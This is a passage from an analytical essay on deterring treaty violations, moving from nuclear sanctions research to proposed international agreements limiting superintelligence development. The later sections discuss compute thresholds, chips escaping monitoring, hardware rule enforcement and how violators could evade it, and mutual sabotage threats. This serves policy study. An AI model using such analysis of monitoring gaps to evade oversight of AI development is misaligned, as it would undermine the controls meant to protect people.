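Complying is then worth yV3 on average, because a false accusation is worth nothing. Violating is worth xV2 + (1 − x). Complying is the better choice when

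x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1.

Suppose x and y are both 0.9 and V3 is 0.6. If V2 is 0.3, the left side is 0.63 + 0.54 = 1.17 and the state complies. If V2 is 0.5, the left side is 0.45 + 0.54 = 0.99 and the state cheats. The monitoring is equally good in both cases, but in the second a caught violator does not suffer enough to deter cheating.

With perfect monitoring, x and y are both 1 and the condition reduces to V3 > V2, meaning that a caught violator must end up worse off than a state that kept the treaty. Lippitz and Strait write that perfect detection would virtually ensure deterrence, but they have already ranked V2 below V3. That ranking makes sense if the response destroys the forbidden weapons or cancels their advantage. If detection comes late, the caught violator has the finished capability, and V2 includes its value. With V2 at 0.7 and V3 at 0.6, perfect monitoring gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9,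 which is below the 1 needed for deterrence, so the state violates the treaty even though it is certain to be caught. The model does not represent time, so late detection can enter it only by raising V2. Punishment then has to be heavy enough to push V2 back below V3.

### False accusations

People who worry about cheating tend to think about x, so they can easily overlook the term yV3. A state that expects an accusation whatever it does has less to lose by cheating. In the example where V2 is 0.3 and the state complies, lowering y from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the left side from 1.17 to 0.99, and the state then cheats.

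The risk of false accusation also raises the penalty needed for late detection to deter cheating. With a gain of 100 and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the penalty had to exceed 111. Suppose a complying state has a 10 per cent chance of being falsely accused and losing 150 as a result. It then loses 15 on average by complying, so the penalty for cheating must exceed 115/0.9, or about 128.

A government can raise x by acting on weaker evidence, but it will then accuse more innocent states, which lowers y. In the table, V2 stays at 0.3 and V3 at 0.6.

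| Policy of the inspecting state | x | y | x(1 − V2) + yV3 | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to good evidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Responds to the slightest evidence | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 | No |
| Waits for near-certain proof | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | No |

Inspections can ease this trade-off by clearing a state that has done nothing wrong, which raises y. Their effect on x is less certain. If satellites have seen only suspicious equipment, inspectors might find the weapon, which would make their government more willing to respond. But the host may refuse them entry or move the weapon before they arrive. Lippitz and Strait point out that after a fruitless inspection the accusing government would struggle to justify a response, even if its satellites had seen the weapon. An inspection can therefore spare a violator the punishment that satellite evidence alone would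 have brought.

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, that the United States has weakened its own threats by punishing states that complied. In his view, a threat of sanctions deters only if a government believes it can avoid them by giving up the bomb. Iraq stayed under severe sanctions after dismantling its weapons programmes, and in 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement. Better inspections would not have prevented these sanctions, because they mostly did not result from mistakes about the facts. Miller recommends prompt sanctions relief after a deal, and suggests putting nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes with the same country.

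### Threats that work and sanctions that fail

Miller believes that threats of sanctions have prevented several countries from seeking nuclear weapons, but sanctions that governments actually imposed seem to have rarely worked. Matthew Fuhrmann's review of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), cites the book's figure that sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent, once a nuclear weapons programme had begun.

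Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this figure is misleading because governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start a programme. A credible threat deters those that depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection, because they have a lot to lose. The governments that start anyway are mostly the ones that sanctions cannot hurt much, and sanctions then fail against them. This is a selection effect, since the cases where sanctions are imposed leave out the governments that the threat deterred. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions this way to judging traffic laws by the number of speeding tickets, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down.

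Suppose a hundred governments are tempted to build a bomb, and seventy of them depend on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions keeps those seventy from starting. The other thirty begin programmes, and sanctions stop four of them. A historian who counted only the cases where sanctions were imposed would find a success rate of 13 per cent, although the policy had prevented or stopped 74 of the 100 possible programmes.

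The historian would find the same 13 per cent if the seventy had never wanted a bomb, so the failures do not prove that the threat worked. Testing it requires comparing countries that depend on the United States with those that do not, before and after the threat became credible. Miller (2014) dates that change to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring sanctions and the United States began to impose them regularly. His MIT dissertation, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation*, uses a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that dependent countries had been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the policy began, and that its deterrent effect largely accounts for the decline in new programmes. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly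 a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

The few successes of imposed sanctions also fit Miller's account, because sanctions should change a government's mind mainly when they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress acted and had not expected sanctions, and both gave up their programmes. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down under international sanctions that Miller thinks were broader than they had expected. Fuhrmann compares this to stock prices, which often barely move when a central bank announces a rise in interest rates that investors already expect.

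Other things also changed in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, which Fuhrmann notes is too close to 1976, the dividing line in Miller's statistics, to separate the two easily. Miller controls for whether each country had ratified the treaty and finds a similar pattern, but the treaty may also have made sanctions easier to justify against any country. Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries began that decade to restrict sales of nuclear technology, though by some accounts it had little effect before the 1990s. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman also credit the Soviet Union, arguing that the superpowers colluded to stop the spread of the bomb because each knew that the other would arm its friends in return.

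These changes could explain Miller's pattern without sanctions only if they held back countries dependent on America more than others. That is possible, since American allies may have relied more on Western suppliers. His evidence that dependence matters still seems fairly strong, but it is less useful for estimating how many nuclear powers there would be without American sanctions.

Miller's results bear less directly on late detection. Bomb programmes usually take years, and sanctions often begin before the work is finished, so the countries that held back may have feared that American pressure would end their programmes, as it did in South Korea and Taiwan. A country under American protection would also suffer from losing it whether or not it had finished a bomb, and probably both fears played a part. The results show that the threat of sanctions can deter, but not how much of the effect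 would remain if every violator were certain to finish a bomb before anyone could respond.

### Whether the threat is carried out

Once a violation is complete, the other parties have less reason to punish the violator. Sanctions will not undo the violation, and they hurt the countries that impose them, which is part of what Iklé meant by a double sacrifice. A violator may expect its trading partners to complain for a year and then resume normal trade.

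The best reason to punish a violation even when it is too late to stop it is that other governments are watching. In Coe's summary of Miller's theory, a threat becomes credible either when Congress binds the government in advance or when the government imposes sanctions. If that is right, sanctions that fail to stop one programme can still help to prevent the next. They may do little to change the behaviour of an isolated regime but still convince a dependent ally that it would suffer the same treatment. A government that drops sanctions because they are not working would then lose this benefit.

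Laws do not guarantee punishment, because governments find ways around them. Fuhrmann notes that the United States gave lower priority to its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets in Afghanistan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested them in 1998. Believers in deterrence would call that success, but it also means that no partner considering a bomb today has recently seen the United States carry out the threat of sanctions against another partner.

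South Korea may become a test of whether the threat of later punishment deters. Trachtenberg (2026) reports in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* that polls show more than 70 per cent of South Koreans want nuclear weapons on their territory, either American or their own. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, think that American policy helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons but is becoming less effective. If the United States came to need an ally more than the ally needed it, the ally could reasonably doubt that it would ever face sanctions.

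### Doubts about finishing first

The discussion so far covers violators that know they will finish before any response takes effect. Real governments have to estimate their own breakout time, the detection delay and the response time, and they can be wrong about all three. Suppose a government expects to finish a project in 12 months and expects any response to take effect in month 15. If technical problems delay the project by four months, the response will take effect first, and the government may not realize this until after it has been detected.

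This doubt makes a given penalty more effective. Suppose the gain is again 100, and the violator puts the chance of timely detection at 30 per cent, late detection at 60 per cent and no detection at 10 per cent. Its average gain is then 70, so the penalty must exceed 70/0.9, or about 78, to deter it, instead of 111. Each shift of ten percentage points from late to timely detection lowers the required penalty by about 11.

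The project may also fail on its own. If there is a one-in-five chance that the weapon never works, the average gain falls from 70 to 56, and a penalty of about 62 is enough to deter the violation, provided that others punish the attempt whether or not it succeeds. If the injured party does not punish a failed attempt, the violator risks less by trying.

Other governments can exploit this uncertainty without promising to catch every violation in time. They can vary the dates of inspections and keep secret what their intelligence agencies can see. They can also prepare several responses of different speeds, so that the violator does not know how soon they would respond.

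But the uncertainty helps deter a violator only if the violator feels it, and leaders who approve secret weapons projects may be more confident than they should be. A careful violator can also reduce its doubts by doing as much lawful preparation as possible and breaking the treaty only for the last step. For a state with plutonium metal and a tested bomb design, that step may take ten days, which leaves little time for anything unexpected to happen. A modest chance of timely detection also cannot make up for a small penalty. If the largest penalty others would impose is 50, and the overall chance of detection stays at 90 per cent, the chance of timely detection has to exceed 55 per cent before the violator is deterred.

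### Violators beyond reach

Even a government determined to punish can take away only what it can reach. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed a similar difficulty in 1986 and called it the "judgment proof" problem. A company that could cause damage worth ten million but owns only one million has too little reason to be careful, because a court cannot make it pay more than it has, however large the fine.

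States can be judgment-proof in much the same way. Suppose the injured parties threaten a penalty of 200 but can inflict only 80 because the violator trades little with them. With a gain of 100 and late detection, deterrence requires a penalty of 111, so the threat fails even if it is sincere. A penalty of 80 would be just enough if the violator saw a 30 per cent chance of timely detection, which would lower the threshold to 78.

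Miller's findings are the nearest thing to evidence that the threat of punishment deters states with something to lose but has little effect on the rest. Miller concludes that since the late 1970s only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" have pursued nuclear weapons. A treaty that relies on punishment will therefore have the most trouble deterring the states that others already worry about.

Finishing the project can also make a violator harder to punish. A country with a working nuclear weapon has less to fear from an attack, so its enemies lose one of their heavier penalties just when they want to use it. An AI capability might conceivably protect its owner in a similar way. Threats made before the violation may therefore overstate what the injured parties can do afterwards, and a would-be violator who understands this will discount them.

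Because some drivers could not pay damages after a crash, lawmakers make drivers buy insurance before they drive. A treaty can similarly give each party something that it would lose by cheating, such as fuel supplies, technology or security guarantees. In the arithmetic, a benefit worth 40 that ends on detection counts the same as a penalty of 40, so the other parties would need to add a penalty of only 71 to reach 111.

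Miller found such inducements less effective than sanctions, but Coe objects that the two work by the same logic and should succeed under the same conditions. He thinks the offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected to receive the benefits whether or not they gave up their programmes. Coe's logic seems right, but an isolated state's rivals may be unwilling to give it benefits large enough to deter it.

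### Exposure as a punishment

If most penalties are hard to impose, exposure itself might be a useful one. In 2021 General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, proposed "deterrence by detection". He argued that threats of punishment had not stopped China's coast guard and maritime militia from intimidating fishing boats in the East China Sea, and that the United States should instead convince an adversary that anything it did would be seen and made public.

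David Trachtenberg of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute sceptical of arms control, calls this a fallacy in a 2023 article reprinted in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, but he sets out the case for it fairly. Frank McKenzie, a retired general, and his co-author Bilal Saab credit the approach with some success against Iran. In 2019 American drones flew over Iranian forces to show them they were being watched. In November 2022 officials released intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack followed. McKenzie and Saab admit that these examples are no guarantee.

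Trachtenberg answers with cases in which exposure did not work. The United States denounced the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and the Russian missile that broke the INF Treaty, but he says Moscow went on cheating in both cases. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though American officials had published satellite photographs and declassified intelligence about the troops on the border.

The selection effect weakens both lists. If the prospect of exposure deterred a violation, Trachtenberg would have no violation to cite, and Iran may never have meant to attack anyone. In his treaty cases, the projects had also already begun when they were exposed. These cases are good evidence that exposure does not make a determined government stop, but weaker evidence that the prospect of exposure never keeps a government from starting.

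The invasion of Ukraine is also a difficult case for the view that punishment afterwards can deter. Vladimir Putin said shortly before the invasion that he expected the West to impose sanctions, and he invaded anyway. The United States had refused to impose them early. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, explained that if you punish people for something they have not done, "they might as well just go ahead and do it". His reasoning is sound, because a penalty deters only if the other side can still avoid it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, asked what use sanctions would be after the bombardment. They would be of little use to the victim, and this is the main weakness of deterrence by punishment. If it fails, the victim suffers both the violation and the cost of the sanctions.

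Trachtenberg does not claim that threats of punishment always work or that exposure is always futile, since he allows that sharing intelligence can unite allies after an attack. A treaty violator may therefore fear exposure mainly because it makes sanctions easier to organise. Shame alone should matter most to governments that depend on the good opinion of others, which are largely the ones that sanctions can hurt.

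Those who discover a breach may also decide not to announce it. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of publicity and international order in the journal *International Organization*, considers when states that know of a violation keep quiet about it, and tests its theory on nuclear non-proliferation. A government might reasonably fear that news of a secret nuclear programme would alarm neighbouring states into starting their own. A violator that expects this silence may have little fear of exposure.

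### What criminologists find

Criminologists have much more data on deterrence than students of treaties do. Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) reports that studies consistently find that police presence deters crime, but find at most a modest effect from lengthening prison sentences that are already long. In his chapter of *Reforming Criminal Justice*, Nagin refines a principle of Cesare Beccaria's and concludes that the certainty of apprehension matters more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2025) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last, and adds that people's estimates of risk often, though not always, affect how much they break rules.

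Applied directly to treaties, this would favour spending on detection and worrying less about the size of the penalty. But a court can punish a burglar in police custody against his will, whereas a state caught by inspectors remains free and may be well armed. Police on a street can also interrupt a burglary, so part of their effect is denial, which is impossible when detection comes late. For a state, "certainty" has to mean certainty that others will respond, which Lippitz and Strait measure with x.

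Whether the finding applies to states also depends on why certainty matters more to criminals than severity. *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, by Engel and Nagin, lists three explanations that researchers have offered. One is that potential criminals like risk. A certain penalty of 110 and an even chance of a penalty of 220 are equal on average, but someone who likes risk prefers the second. Some governments also like risk, and Iklé thought that adventurous ones were more likely to cheat. Another explanation is stigma, which falls on anyone who is caught, whatever the sentence. This applies to states only to the extent that exposure hurts them.

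The third explanation is that criminals give little weight to years in prison that lie far ahead. Governments that run weapons programmes plan years ahead, so they may be less prone to this, but a leader who expects to leave office soon may care little about sanctions that will fall on a successor. Delay weakens a penalty even for a patient government. If it discounts penalties by 10 per cent for each year of delay, a penalty of 150 that arrives after five years counts as only about 89 today. In the running example, that is below the 111 needed to deter when detection comes late, although an immediate penalty of 150 would have been enough.

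## The view that violations must be prevented, not punished

Punishment is least likely to deter governments that have the least to lose, and no penalty repairs the damage if one of them violates the treaty. The parties to most treaties can tolerate an occasional violation, but a third group of writers thinks some violations are too dangerous to allow even once. They want agreements that let others stop a violator before it finishes, which requires a longer breakout time (T), a shorter detection delay (D), or a shorter response time (R).

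The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, takes this view of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its researchers expect that building it with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. Over decades, even a good deterrent is likely to fail at some point. If threats of punishment gave a 95 per cent chance of no violation each year, the chance of twenty years without one would be about 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20).

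A government that shared MIRI's fears would have no reason to cheat, because it would expect the finished project to destroy it too. Scher and colleagues therefore call the incentive to cheat illusory. But the agreement also has to restrain a government that disagrees and expects to control what it builds. The value of a completed violation, G, may be enormous for that government, so Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on penalties alone.

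### Limiting what each party holds

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. MIRI's researchers would apply a similar principle to AI, through a coalition led by the United States and China.

The main limits concern training, the computation that sets a model's weights. Researchers measure its scale in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The unit for chips is the H100, an Nvidia AI processor. The table gives the limits, including one on post-training (further training of an existing model) that appears in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

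| What the coalition would control | Limit | Main effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval and monitoring above 10²² | Lengthens T, because a violator starts from weaker models |
| Post-training | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Lengthens T |
| Chips | Monitored facilities for any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Shortens D |
| Research | Ban on work that brings general-purpose AI closer to superintelligence or undermines monitoring | Keeps T from shrinking |

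The limit on chips supports the limits on training. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use half of that. Sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size, which would have cost around $500,000 in 2025, could therefore do little that the coalition worries about. The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation.

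The research ban is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They include it because better algorithms keep reducing the computation a model needs, by a factor of about three each year on past trends. If that continued, a limit of sixteen H100 chips today would be equivalent to a limit of about five next year and less than one after three years. Some single advances save more, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saved a factor of about seven. A government watching only chips might therefore think that a rival needed a year to break out when it needed two months.

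Enforcing the ban is harder than counting chips. A post on secret projects by MIRI's governance team cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed fewer than sixteen H100s to develop and test, too few for the chip limits to catch. The post suggests watching the researchers instead, through interviews, employment checks and auditors inside former AI laboratories. It offers a guess that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, algorithmic progress might fall to a third of its present rate. Stopping researchers would not help much once AI systems could do the research themselves, which is one reason MIRI wants an agreement soon.

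The same author also guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, although the number should fall as chips wear out. On the assumptions above, 10,000 of them would take nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, while 500,000 would take about five days. All 500,000 would need several hundred megawatts, so a violator could hardly run them in one place unnoticed. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so the coalition could not say with confidence how much time it would have to respond, even to a violator with only 10,000 chips.

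The monitored chips may be a bigger problem than the hidden ones. The coalition would let them stay in use so that people could keep the benefits of existing models, but a state could expel the inspectors and start training on them the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this makes the breakout time too short. They write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition scrapped existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. They chose the milder version to balance benefits and drawbacks, and are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce would compensate for the shorter breakout time. The agreement therefore depends on a fast response much more than its long list of limits suggests.

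Scher and colleagues say even the milder version would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the United States' technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. Scrapping the chips would sacrifice much more. They mention intermediate options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or placing important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it. With either option, a state that broke the agreement would immediately lose the use of its chips, and T would include the time it took to replace them.

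### Rules built into the chips

Limits could also be built into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, examine "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would carry a second processor, in a tamper-resistant casing, that could prove what the chip had computed or stop it from computing certain things. The technology is still a proposal, and governments that distrust each other would have to agree on the design and oversee the factories.

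Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, the chips report what they have done and governments respond to any breach. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training an untested model above a certain size, and accept new rules only if all or most of the parties have signed them. The ruleset agreement looks safer because a state cannot leave suddenly. It could make new chips without the restrictions, but that would take time, during which the others could react.

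They nevertheless think the verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, because it would leave a violator with a smaller lead. Suppose the injured party's only response is to start the same project. The violator's lead is then the time the injured party takes to detect the breach, decide what to do and get its chips working on the project. Under verification alone, the chips are ready, so if detection and the decision each take a week, the violator leads by two weeks. Under a ruleset, a violator may have spent years secretly finding a way around the restrictions, while the others still have to unlock their own chips. If that takes four months, the violator's lead grows to about four and a half months.

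A flaw in the software would be especially dangerous, because a violator might use it to free a very large number of chips at once. If changing the rules required unanimous consent, the violator could also refuse to sign any change that released the other states, leaving them bound by restrictions it had escaped.

Aarne and Petrie use a small model to ask when this lead would tempt a state. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and winning an AI race is worth W. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If k is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat would otherwise win, cheating does not pay when

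W(1 − k)w < 1.

With W at 1.5 and k at 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if w exceeds about 0.74. A two-week lead might not raise a state's chances that far above one-half, but a lead of several months could. The threshold is sensitive to the value of winning. If W is 2, it falls to 0.56, and k would have to be about a third to bring it back to 0.75.

In this model the injured party only joins the race and does not punish the violator. Joining the race is one of Iklé's restorative measures, and he objected that these let a caught cheater break even. In the model a caught cheater can end up worse off, because the race might end in a catastrophe that the agreement had protected it from. But the violator's decision depends on its own estimate of k. A government that sees no risk in racing sets k at zero, and with W at 1.5 it will cheat if it puts its chances of winning above two-thirds. Aarne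 and Petrie also admit that most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, so the model somewhat understates the appeal of cheating.

They prefer verification, with one exception. If a violator could gain a decisive advantage within hours, nobody could respond in time, and only chips that blocked the forbidden work would help. They do not find such a fast breakout very plausible at present. Verification alone has another disadvantage. If an agreement collapsed, everyone would already have unrestricted chips ready for the forbidden work, and the race that followed could be very fast.

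### Responding faster

Settling the response in advance, as Ranger proposed for the INF Treaty, saves the time governments spend deciding but not the time their measures take to work. Suppose governments would take four months to agree on sanctions, and the sanctions would take another eight to hurt. If the treaty made them automatic, they would hurt eight months after detection instead of twelve, which is still too late to stop a project that will be finished in six. An automatic cut-off of chips or cloud computing could work within days, so nearly all the delay for that kind of measure comes from deciding to use it.

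Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for the steps before a response. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the agreement's Executive Council. They add that even five days may be too long, because a secret project with 10,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than three days.

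The inspection deadlines also have a gap. The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could indefinitely block an inspection of itself. The procedure should work well enough against smaller countries, but the two countries most capable of a breakout would have to rely on their own intelligence about each other and decide for themselves whether to act.

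Another way to speed up the response is to stay ready to resume the forbidden activity. The United States learned this when its informal moratorium with the Soviet Union on nuclear testing ended. The Soviets began a large series of tests on 1 September 1961, after preparing in secret. The Americans exploded a device underground two weeks later, but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

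The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, demanded four safeguards in return for supporting the 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They wanted an active programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. The last of these shortened the detection time, D. The others shortened the response time, R, partly by keeping the scientists whom a new test series would need. Kennedy accepted the conditions.

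The same measure could limit a violator's lead in AI. Suppose a forbidden project takes six months, and the injured party detects it after two months and spends another month deciding what to do. If the injured party's own teams are ready, they finish the same work in month 9, three months after the violator. If the teams have dispersed and need ten months instead of six, they finish in month 13, seven months after the violator.

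But people and equipment kept ready to respond to a violation can also be used to commit one. Each party would see the other's prepared teams and wonder what they were for, and each reduction in one side's R would also reduce the T that its rival had to worry about. The 1963 safeguards avoided some of this because underground testing remained legal, which gave the laboratories lawful work. But the arms race continued underground, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. An AI agreement strict enough to satisfy MIRI would leave the prepared teams no equivalent lawful work.

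MIRI's post discusses a middle option, a closely supervised project limited to as many chips as a secret one might have, to learn what a cheat could achieve. This would help governments estimate T, which otherwise becomes more uncertain every year. Its author has mixed feelings, sometimes comparing the project to security testing and sometimes to chasing "a ghost off of a cliff".

Notice periods can also give other states time to respond before forbidden work begins, if the departing state leaves lawfully. Many treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, provided it gives warning. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice. During that time, the departing state would have to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. The other states could still act against it after it left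 if it pursued superintelligence.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice instead, because he is worried that a country outside the agreement might acquire the chips for a training run at the limit and begin to build a data centre. The fastest such build took about four months, so he argues that members should be free to resume by then. He estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. If so, a leader that stood still through twelve months' notice while its rival advanced at its usual pace would lose its lead, but after four months it would keep about three months of it.

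A notice period therefore adds to R whenever withdrawal is the response. A long notice period gives members more warning when a state withdraws openly, but it also delays their own withdrawal when another state breaks out. Drafters could avoid this conflict by letting members suspend their obligations immediately after a proven breach and requiring long notice only for other withdrawals. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already lets a state suspend a treaty after a material breach, normally with three months' notice but sooner in cases of special urgency.

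Withdrawal notice periods in earlier treaties vary widely. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required six months' notice, its successor New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. Finke's four months is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that two other scholars compared. A state that cheats while remaining a member gives no notice at all, whatever period the treaty requires.

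### Disabling the project before it is finished

A government that cannot count on a treaty to slow a rival's AI project can threaten to disable the project. In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate its argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent geopolitical advantage, so capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival. The threatened acts range from covert interference and cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres and their power supply. With the right precautions, these threats could create a stable system of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which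 nobody would start a dangerous project because everyone would expect it to fail.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement that includes a similar threat. If credible evidence showed that anyone, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, the agreement would authorise members to take "Protective Actions". Outside emergencies, members would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could seize chips or disable facilities by cyber or military means. They would have to keep their actions proportionate, explain publicly what would end them, and stop once the threat was gone. Unlike under MAIM, inspections and declarations would already be in place, so a government would have better evidence and could try milder measures first.

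In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluate MAIM as an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would answer a bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A country hit by a nuclear attack can retaliate hours or days later with its surviving submarines, so the threat works even if the response is slow. But sabotage works only before the project is finished, because destroying a data centre does not remove model weights that the violator has already copied.

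MAIM must therefore still meet the condition D + R < T, but it makes the condition easier to meet. If a project takes twelve months, sanctions that take eight months to have an effect leave four months for detection, while sabotage that takes one month leaves eleven. Sabotage can also delay a project until slower measures take effect. If the others discover the project in month 9 and set it back by six months in month 10, it will finish in month 18, and sanctions imposed on discovery will take effect in month 17. If they discover it in month 12, it will finish before either sabotage or sanctions can take effect.

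David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI agreement, identified this dependence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025). Proposals to stop AI projects by force assume that others can monitor progress and interrupt it at some level early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the related criticism that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's authors acknowledge. Satellites can show a large data centre under construction, but not what its chips are computing or whether a better algorithm has just halved the time left. Observers can learn more about the progress of a weapons programme from its missile silos and enrichment plants.

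In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, also at MIRI, argue that a system of mutual sabotage threats would be stable only if states could see into each other's projects and interfere with them. Both are probably possible now because the most advanced training requires many thousands of chips, but this could change. They also point out that the main projects would need security strong enough to keep their work from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt it. A company that improved its security for good reasons could unintentionally weaken the deterrent.

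*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers mutual deterrence to an arms race but describes how deterrence might fail. Better defences and AI-assisted surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten only missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's territory is much harder to believe than a threat of sabotage or a cyberattack, and the injured state might hesitate until it was too late.

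Critics also doubt that governments would act soon enough even with good information. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival, and Oscar Delaney and Abecassis make the same argument. It bears on R, since a government that takes a year to grasp the danger responds a year late. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will be aware of the stakes. They add that if a state let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, even its allies would be alarmed, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

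That reply is convincing if a rival announces its actions. It is less convincing if the rival advances gradually, so that each new model is only a little better than the last and no particular month seems to justify an attack. Under an agreement with fixed limits, a training run above the threshold would at least give governments a definite event to react to.

### Striking on a false alarm

A government that waits for proof may respond too late, and one that acts early may attack a harmless project. Suppose a rival's forbidden project would do the government 100 units of harm if finished, and a strike, with the retaliation it might provoke, would do it 20. Striking then seems worthwhile when the probability that the project is real and close to completion is above 20 per cent. A government that struck at that threshold would be wrong four times out of five. If the finished project would do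 1,000 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent, so the more the government fears the project, the less evidence it needs.

Even good intelligence may produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of running a forbidden project in a given year, and the warning system catches 90 per cent of real projects but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of innocent years. Real projects then trigger alarms in 1.8 per cent of years, and false alarms occur in 4.9 per cent. Only about 27 per cent of alarms are real, but that exceeds the 20 per cent threshold, so the government in the example strikes.

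The rival can make the same calculation. If it expects an attack whether or not it complies, it has less reason to comply, as Lippitz and Strait showed for false accusations. It may also disperse and conceal its lawful data centres to protect them, which makes them look more suspicious. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing threats of this size have sometimes started preventive wars. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both under mutual sabotage threats and in an American race for dominance.

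Scher and colleagues try to reduce the danger by requiring credible evidence and an account of what the attacker is targeting. Members would agree beforehand not to treat a measured action as aggression, and the Executive Council would review each one afterwards. The review would work best against members other than the United States and China, because the Council decides by consensus and either country could block a finding against itself. The emergency exception also gives governments the most freedom to act when they have had the least time to check their evidence. The promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep after a mistaken strike, since the victim would know it had done nothing wrong.

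Inspections and direct communication would help more than a review after the fact. If inspectors can enter a suspected data centre within a day, a government that has a week to respond can check the alarm first. If it has only hours, it must either act without checking or accept the risk that the alarm is true.

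## What states did after they detected violations

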